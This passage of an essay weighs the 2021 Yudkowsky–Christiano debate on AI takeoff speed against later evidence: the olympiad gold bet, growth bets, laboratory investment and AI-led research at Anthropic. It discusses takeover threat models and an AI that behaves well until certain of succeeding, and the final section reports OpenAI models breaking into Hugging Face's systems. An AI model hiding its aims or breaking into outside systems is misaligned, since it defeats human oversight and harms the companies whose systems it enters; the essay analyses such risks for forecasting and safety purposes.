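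He would have been more surprised if DeepMind had been trying hard to learn these games quickly and had failed. DeepMind apparently hadn't been trying hard, and it published a similar result at almost the same time. Yudkowsky agreed that a fourfold gain over two years was the normal speed of software improvement and told Christiano, "you win a Bayes point". He partly blamed himself for rushing in with exciting news. Neither man had written down a probability beforehand, so nobody can calculate how much the result favored Christiano. The 3.8 was also only Gwern's guess from a graph.

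Christiano said his view would be seriously challenged if a clever idea in an uncrowded field led to a big AI application, for instance if this Atari work had turned out to be crucial for making robots useful. Yudkowsky thought the line of research that leads to general AI could easily be as neglected as the Atari work.

### The olympiad bet

Yudkowsky and Christiano finally found a clear disagreement about when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), where school students try to solve six hard problems in two sessions of four and a half hours. Researchers had already proposed this goal as the "IMO grand challenge". Christiano's first reaction was that it was significantly more than five years away. He gave it about a 1% chance of happening by 2024, soon raised that to perhaps 2%, and gave it less than a 4% chance by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky said he wouldn't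 be at all surprised by a run of shocking headlines in 2023 followed by a gold in 2024, and gave it at least a 16% chance by the end of 2025.

Christiano then looked up old problems and medal cutoffs and raised his forecasts. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, recorded his final forecasts as 8% for a gold at any olympiad from 2022 to 2025 and 4% for solving the hardest problem at one of them. Gold seemed easier because solving four problems is sometimes enough, and an AI would have several chances to get a set of problems that happened to suit machines. The hardest problem was defined as problem 6, or as problem 3 if problem 6 was geometry or if problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics.

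They scored the bet in bits. Yudkowsky would gain log2(16/8) = 1 bit if there was a gold, and Christiano would gain log2(92/84), about 0.13 bits, if there wasn't. These unequal stakes were fair because both men thought a gold unlikely. Nobody was likely to learn much from the bet. Even if Yudkowsky's 16% was exactly right, his average gain would be 0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13, or 0.05 bits, and he would need about twenty such bets to expect to be one bit ahead. If Christiano had stayed at 4% for gold, he would have stood to lose two bits on a gold instead of one.

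Christiano said in advance that if an AI won gold, he would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. He would raise both by less if the AI won gold without being able to solve the hardest problems, and he would not change either for a silver or bronze.

Christiano also regretted that the bet didn't test any view peculiar to Yudkowsky. He supposed that most people in deep learning would put the chance of a gold medal above 16%, and one commenter took Yudkowsky's side of the bet but said the two of them probably had different reasons. Someone could expect a gold medal because computers and training methods were improving steadily, and still agree with Christiano about takeoff.

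By 2025 the two men's wording had caused some confusion, because Yudkowsky had spoken of the technical capability existing by the end of that year and Christiano of an AI built before the olympiad. A reader had set up a prediction market for the bet, Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, and Christiano said in a comment there that he would judge by the July 2025 contest alone. The AI had to exist before 15 July, keep to the students' time limits and solve enough problems, with no partial credit. It could write ordinary proofs or formal ones. A company could let its system try many approaches and pick one automatically, but couldn't run a hundred attempts and report the best. Christiano would accept the company's own grading if it looked defensible.

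In the same comment he wrote that public progress in mathematics over four years had been "near the 90th percentile" of what he expected. He thought he had first made the ordinary mistake of overestimating how hard the problems were in a field he knew well, and had then kept his final number too low because he wanted to be consistent.

OpenAI announced its result on 19 July (Willison, 2025, *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*), and Google DeepMind followed two days later. Each company's system solved the first five problems and scored 35 points out of 42, the cutoff for gold. Both were language models that wrote their proofs in English within the students' time limits. Three former medallists graded OpenAI's proofs, while the olympiad's own graders marked Google's.

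Neither system solved problem 6, which was the hardest under Christiano's rule because it was a combinatorics problem. DeepMind had solved problem 6 the year before, but that was an algebra problem, problem 3 was combinatorics that year, and the system took days. So AI won gold, which Christiano had given an 8% chance, but did not solve the hardest problem, which he had given 4%. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) calls the outcome of the bet not very clear-cut for this reason. But the one-bit bet was about gold, and Yudkowsky won it by the criteria Christiano had published. The market was to resolve to yes if either man acknowledged a success, and a commenter under Christiano's post later reported that it had, "with Paul confirming".

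### What the gold medals say about takeoff

Before the contest, Epoch AI warned in *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* (2025) that even a gold might reveal nothing new if the problems happened to need little creativity. Afterwards, its *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) concluded that this was more or less what had happened. It used difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. The five solved problems were rated 5 to 25, and the unsolved one was rated 50, a level only two other olympiad problems had reached since 2000. A Google model had already solved a problem rated 30 that May, and DeepMind's 2024 system had solved one rated 40.

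The contest showed that AI's ability lay somewhere between medium and brutal problems, which people who followed the subject already knew. If one more medium problem had been replaced by a hard one, the same two systems might have missed gold, and Christiano would have gained his eighth of a bit. Epoch AI did see progress in reliability, because each system could submit only one answer per problem and the five proofs had no logical gaps.

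A medal is also a threshold, so steady improvement will look sudden when a system crosses it. DeepMind scored 28 points in 2024 and 35 in 2025. Alexander Wei of OpenAI described his company's gold as the next step in a progression from problems that take the best humans a tenth of a minute to those that take one minute, ten minutes and now about a hundred. This looks like the kind of smooth trend Christiano extrapolates. Yudkowsky could answer that Wei identified the trend afterwards, and that in 2021 nobody knew which trend to extrapolate.

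How AI won the medals is better evidence about takeoff than the fact that it won them. Noam Brown of OpenAI said that a small team had pursued an idea few people believed in, and that the result surprised many of the company's researchers. Yudkowsky's view readily allows for ideas like that. But Google reached the same score on the same five problems that week, using a somewhat different method. Two rich companies had invested heavily and neither got far ahead of the other, as Christiano would expect in a crowded field.

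Christiano's promise to raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50% therefore looks too generous. That is a change of about 1.2 bits in the odds, which is more evidence than the bet could provide. In the same post, he had explained that the bet was weak evidence about continuity because theorem proving had attracted little investment and offered almost no trend to extrapolate. The gold medal is much better evidence that AI was improving faster than he had expected. Faster progress means the dangerous period will come sooner, but it doesn't show whether that period will last years or hours.

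### A bet on growth

Before Yudkowsky got to the olympiad, he listed several things that seemed more likely on Christiano's view than on his own. They included ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year, $10 trillion spent on training one AI model, and world output doubling in some four-year period before the end of the world. Christiano didn't expect many programmers to earn that much either, and he thought people would have to face the risks of misaligned AI before anyone spent $10 trillion on a model, but he was happy to bet on economic growth.

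He gave a 25% chance that the economy would grow by more than 10% a year for four consecutive years before 2045 because of automation rather than, for example, recovery from a pandemic. Four years of 10% growth compound to 46%, so this test requires less growth than his doubling test. Yudkowsky would win if the end came before four such years could happen, for example if growth jumped from below 10% one year to 50% the next.

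This bet is about takeoff itself, but scoring it also requires a probability from Yudkowsky. If he gave the four years 5%, for example, Christiano would gain log2(25/5), or 2.3 bits, if they arrived. If they didn't arrive by 2045, Yudkowsky would gain about 0.3 bits, even if the only reason was that AI was still too weak to transform anything. Christiano admitted that the terms were unsatisfying, because it would be very hard for Yudkowsky to win before 2045 unless the world was about to end, which would leave him little time to use his winnings.

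## What AI progress since 2021 shows

### The crowded mainstream

In November 2021, Yudkowsky asked Christiano whether his view required world-changing AI to come out of mainstream research and not "a weird corner" of the field. Christiano said that something like that was "definitely a load-bearing assumption". He didn't think the method behind such AI had to be the most profitable way of doing anything yet, but he expected far more people to be betting on it than were working on language models in 2021. He estimated that language modelling was then 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller than the semiconductor industry.

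World chip sales in 2021 were a little over $500 billion, so his ratio puts language modelling at between $50 million and $500 million a year. In 2025 Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta made roughly $400 billion in capital investments, much of it in data centres for AI, while chip sales were just under $800 billion. Even if only a tenth of that investment counted as AI, the field would be 20 times smaller than semiconductors, compared with at least 1,000 times smaller in 2021. Christiano has said that Yudkowsky used to expect real AI to come from a small group rather than a large industry. The record clearly favours Christiano on this point, although spending has not yet reached the trillions he imagined by the time AI mattered.

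Revenue has risen quickly too. Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the leading AI companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate early in 2026. The yearly figures suggest an acceleration, though on a logarithmic chart the growth looks much like a straight line. The growth rates rise partly because OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total increases, the total's growth rate rises even if neither company's does.

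The leading laboratories have also stayed close together. Anthropic rates models on an index called AECI, which combines many test results into one number, and its own best models had been gaining about 13.6 points a year. The Japanese site oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists OpenAI's o1 at 142.5 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released a few months after o1's first version, at 140. The difference equals about two months of progress at that rate.

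Yudkowsky can point to o1, an early "reasoning model" that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of ability and attributed it to such models. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its own index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, some months before o1 came out, so the dates fit only roughly. A new training method may therefore have nearly doubled the speed of progress. But it came from one of the richest laboratories, and the others had it within months.

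### Smaller forecasts

Neither man made many forecasts precise enough to score. The table compares some of their claims, and one question Yudkowsky asked, with what has happened since.

| In 2021 | By late 2026 | Favours |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky asked whether one company might suddenly sell much better translation | General language models from the big laboratories translate very well | Christiano, weakly |
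| Yudkowsky thought AI might end the world before regulators approved true self-driving cars | Driverless taxis carry paying passengers in some cities | Christiano, weakly |
| Yudkowsky would look to lightly regulated products, such as coding assistants, for a big jump in income | Coding is among AI's most successful uses | Yudkowsky |
| Yudkowsky expected ordinary growth until the end; Christiano expected a boom first | World output still grows at about 3% a year | Neither yet |
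| Christiano expected AI to take over AI research gradually, years before the end | AI leads part of the research at Anthropic | Christiano, so far |

Christiano thought ten competent people might well outperform Google Translate, but he didn't expect an unknown company to do so for widely spoken languages at Google's prices. He wouldn't say how surprised he would be if one did, because he hadn't studied what Google spent and earned on translation. What happened fits his general view, but he gets little credit for it because he never gave a probability.

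Self-driving taxis are also weak evidence. Regulators took years to approve them, city by city, as Yudkowsky would expect, and nobody can yet buy a car that drives itself everywhere. But regulators did allow the taxis to operate before any world-ending catastrophe.

Yudkowsky's remark about coding assistants was a good one. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic reported in August that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code the company added to its products. A software company can adopt such a tool without asking a regulator. Christiano would also have expected software to change early, so this evidence supports Yudkowsky's explanation of where AI meets resistance more than his forecast of a sudden end.

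### Ordinary growth

The International Monetary Fund puts world growth at a little over 3% in both 2024 and 2025, and the American economy grew 2 to 3% in each year. At 3% a year, output grows by about 13% in four years. Doubling in four years requires 19% a year, so the world is nowhere near that pace. Both men expected ordinary growth at this stage, so these figures don't favour either view.

Christiano's test can't come out in favor of a slow takeoff until output has doubled over four years. If growth is 3% in 2026 and then climbs to 10%, 25% and 42%, that would happen at the end of 2029. If AI takes over in 2027 after another year or two of ordinary growth, the takeoff will have been fast by his definition, however gradually the technology improved.

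Output can also grow smoothly while technology changes a great deal. One reader of the 2021 debate tried some toy examples and was surprised by how little a large technical change affected GDP. Suppose people spend a tenth of their money on some product, and its makers learn to produce ten times as much at a tenth of the price. If people still spend a tenth of their money on it, total output rises by a factor of 10^0.1, or 26%. Spread over five years, that is less than 5% a year.

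The same reader pointed out that housing and health care already make up 30 to 35% of the economy and take a larger share as people get richer. If they don't get cheaper, they limit how fast other industries can raise total output. Suppose a third of workers are in housing and health care, everything else becomes free to produce, and people want all goods in the same proportions as before. If everyone moves into those two industries, output triples and then can't grow further. That is more than a doubling, so the argument doesn't rule out Christiano's boom. But it means AI would probably have to build houses and care for patients before growth became very fast, and Yudkowsky expected the most obstruction in those industries.

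In mathematics, too, AI's abilities have grown faster than its effect on the economy. The systems that won olympiad gold in 2025 could write proofs that most people can't, but an olympiad proof adds almost nothing to output, so the result wouldn't be visible in growth figures. That fits Yudkowsky's belief that a very powerful AI could exist in an economy that looks normal. Christiano could answer that these systems are weaker precursors, since they visibly surpass most people at something hard and haven't taken over the world. The result is slightly awkward for Ngo, who expected narrow systems to provide superhuman help with research, because general-purpose language models won the medals.

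### AI doing AI research

There is now also evidence on whether AI will take over AI research well before the end of the world, as Christiano expected, or only at the end. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* set out three things for the public to follow: how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and where its computing power goes. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February.

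The estimate rests on ratings from Anthropic's own models, and "led" still means under human supervision. The models may overrate their own contributions, and a slightly different line between helping and leading could change the figure a lot. Sizov (2026), in *Anthropic стверджує, що Клод керує 26% її досліджень та розробок*, adds that Claude collaborated with staff on about 90% of their work and that more than 30,000 agents were working at the company at once.

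Christiano can say that this is the intermediate stage he predicted. AI first helped with research, and now leads a quarter of it but not yet all. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar stage at another company. OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge the results. The company hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

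Others see the same change as very abrupt. Häggström (2026), in *Crunch time is now more than ever*, calls the change over twelve months "nothing short of a paradigm shift". If Claude's share was 1% in February, the odds that it led a given piece of work rose from 1:99 to 26:74, a roughly 35-fold increase in six months. At that rate, the odds double about every five weeks, and another six months would take the share above 90%, though the last tasks may be harder to hand over than the first.

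A share like this can rise quickly even when the AI improves steadily. Suppose most research tasks take a person between four and ten hours. As an AI improves from managing three-hour tasks to managing ten-hour ones, it goes from leading almost none of the research tasks to leading nearly all of them. So the rise from 1% to 26% doesn't by itself show a sudden gain in ability. But it is an example of what Yudkowsky warned about, that a smooth trend can hide when something important happens.

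AI can also lead research without speeding it up. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that by August interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked, and that human attention had become the bottleneck. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

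METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, examined the effect on overall progress using Anthropic's internal data and interviews with staff. According to Globaia's summary, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026, and it ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Most of the gain came from AI helping researchers. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, although researchers saw "signs of life".

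Outsiders can't fully check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of what METR saw had several plausible interpretations. The direction agrees with Anthropic's own account from August, when the company thought AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast.

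Doubling the rate of AI progress probably requires researchers to work much more than twice as fast, because they still have to wait for chips and experiments. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research guesses that staff would have to work about five times as fast, and takes the AI Futures Project's model to imply about eight times. Anthropic's earlier figures implied about forty times. If the rate of progress rises as a fixed power of the speed of labour, staff working four times as fast would multiply it by 1.8 on Redwood's guess, 1.6 on the AI Futures Project's model and 1.3 on Anthropic's figures. Depending on the estimate, the same fourfold gain could therefore mean that recursive self-improvement is well under way or that it has barely begun.

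Chips may hold progress back less than outsiders assumed. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that recent gains in capability have come mostly from better algorithms, and that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less computing power than public estimates suggest. Automated researchers can improve algorithms without a new chip factory, which makes a fast takeoff inside one company easier to imagine. But Kaplan thinks compute may still be the most important resource for research, so he doesn't settle whether experiments will become the bottleneck.

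### What counts as a jump

Kaplan's figures are also relevant to the old argument about perplexity. He was replying to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had proposed that companies use pretraining loss to help set shared limits on AI development. Pretraining loss is closely related to perplexity. Kaplan objected that it doesn't measure what models learn afterwards from reinforcement learning.

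GPT-4o and o1 have about the same loss, 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on AECI. At Anthropic's usual rate of progress, that 15.5-point gap is more than a year of improvement, and it doesn't appear in the loss. GPT-4.5 has a much lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but a lower AECI score (137 against 149). Gwern and Yudkowsky were right that people can't infer a model's abilities from the trend in loss. Anyone who took smooth progress in perplexity as evidence of smooth progress in abilities was relying on the wrong measure, but Christiano had also offered to bet on benchmarks and revenue, so these results don't refute his view.

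AECI has its own problems. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI has no scale on which one more unit always means the same amount of improvement, as one more degree Celsius does for temperature. Ten points at the top of an index might be a much bigger gain than ten points at the bottom, or a smaller one. METR's finding that the pace doubled partly depends on the choice of scale, as would any claim that progress had been perfectly steady.

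The answer also depends on which models people can see. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that someone looking only at released models could see a single step at Anthropic's Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. When the company's unreleased models are included, the same period looks like a general acceleration. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above Anthropic's earlier trend, or about five months ahead of it. That is a noticeable jump in a field moving this fast, but far smaller than the ten-year jumps in AI Impacts' study.

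### Who has claimed to be right

Christiano's defenders can cite the huge investment in AI, the race among several laboratories and the long period in which AI has been useful without being catastrophic. One former MIRI employee recalls understanding Yudkowsky to mean that AI would go from almost no capacity for intellectual work to overpowering humanity within days, weeks or months. If that was his forecast, it was wrong, because AI has been doing intellectual work for years without overpowering humanity. This is weaker evidence against what he wrote in 2021, when he allowed for years of impressive and profitable systems before a catastrophe.

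Yudkowsky's defenders can cite the olympiad bet, the unchanged growth figures and how often careful forecasters have underestimated the pace. According to Mowshowitz, METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Cotra also underestimated the pace in January 2026, when she extended the trend in "time horizon", the length of software task an AI completes about half the time, and forecast 24 hours by the end of the year.

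The best model at the time managed about five hours. In March, Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the next model, released two and a half months later, reached about twelve. On the old trend, doubling would have taken more than six months. The estimate's uncertainty ranged from 5.3 to 66 hours, so there could have been almost no progress or far more than she expected, but she concluded that her forecast had been much too conservative. After METR's assessment, Cotra (2026) wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration compounds, leads to superintelligence within a year.

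These errors show that AI is progressing faster than people who extrapolate trends had expected, but not that the trends broke in the way Yudkowsky described. Fast progress can surprise forecasters every few months even if it contains no sudden jumps.

Christiano has changed his forecast a good deal. He once gave a slow takeoff, by his own definition, about a two in three chance. A commenter under *Reevaluating AGI ruin in 2026* reports a recent conversation in which he gave it only 40%. The same commenter thinks Christiano has predicted better than Yudkowsky, though not by much. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that in November Christiano predicted very rapid progress very soon, with a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months.

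That is a large concession on the doubling test, since the economy has hardly started to accelerate. It is a much smaller one on Christiano's original reason for expecting gradual change, which was that slightly worse systems would come before the decisive one. *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* (Linch, 2026) describes the present as the "early-to-middle stages" of recursive self-improvement. If that is right, the takeoff is lasting longer than a few hours, because people have had time to write about it while it is under way.

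Yudkowsky has put less emphasis on how AI develops on the way to superintelligence. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. They say that some things are hard to predict, such as when superintelligence will arrive, but that the outcome is easier to predict. Years of gradual progress don't refute that argument, nor does the fact that people have survived today's weaker systems support it.

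### Learning from weaker systems

Christiano hoped that people would learn about alignment from failures that were not fatal, and one such failure happened in 2026. Sizov reports that OpenAI paused some training after finding that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody would get a warning like this from a weaker system if AI became dangerous only in its last few hours of development.

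But it is evidence that people noticed a failure, which is easier than learning how to prevent the next one. Yudkowsky mainly worried about an AI that behaves well until it is certain of succeeding, and people can learn little about such an AI from models they caught breaking into a company. The time for learning is also getting shorter. If AI progress is now twice as fast, researchers who would have had two years between a warning and a dangerous system have one, and they will get less done in that time unless alignment research also doubles in speed. Christiano himself now wants AI developers to pause until alignment and security are in a much better state.
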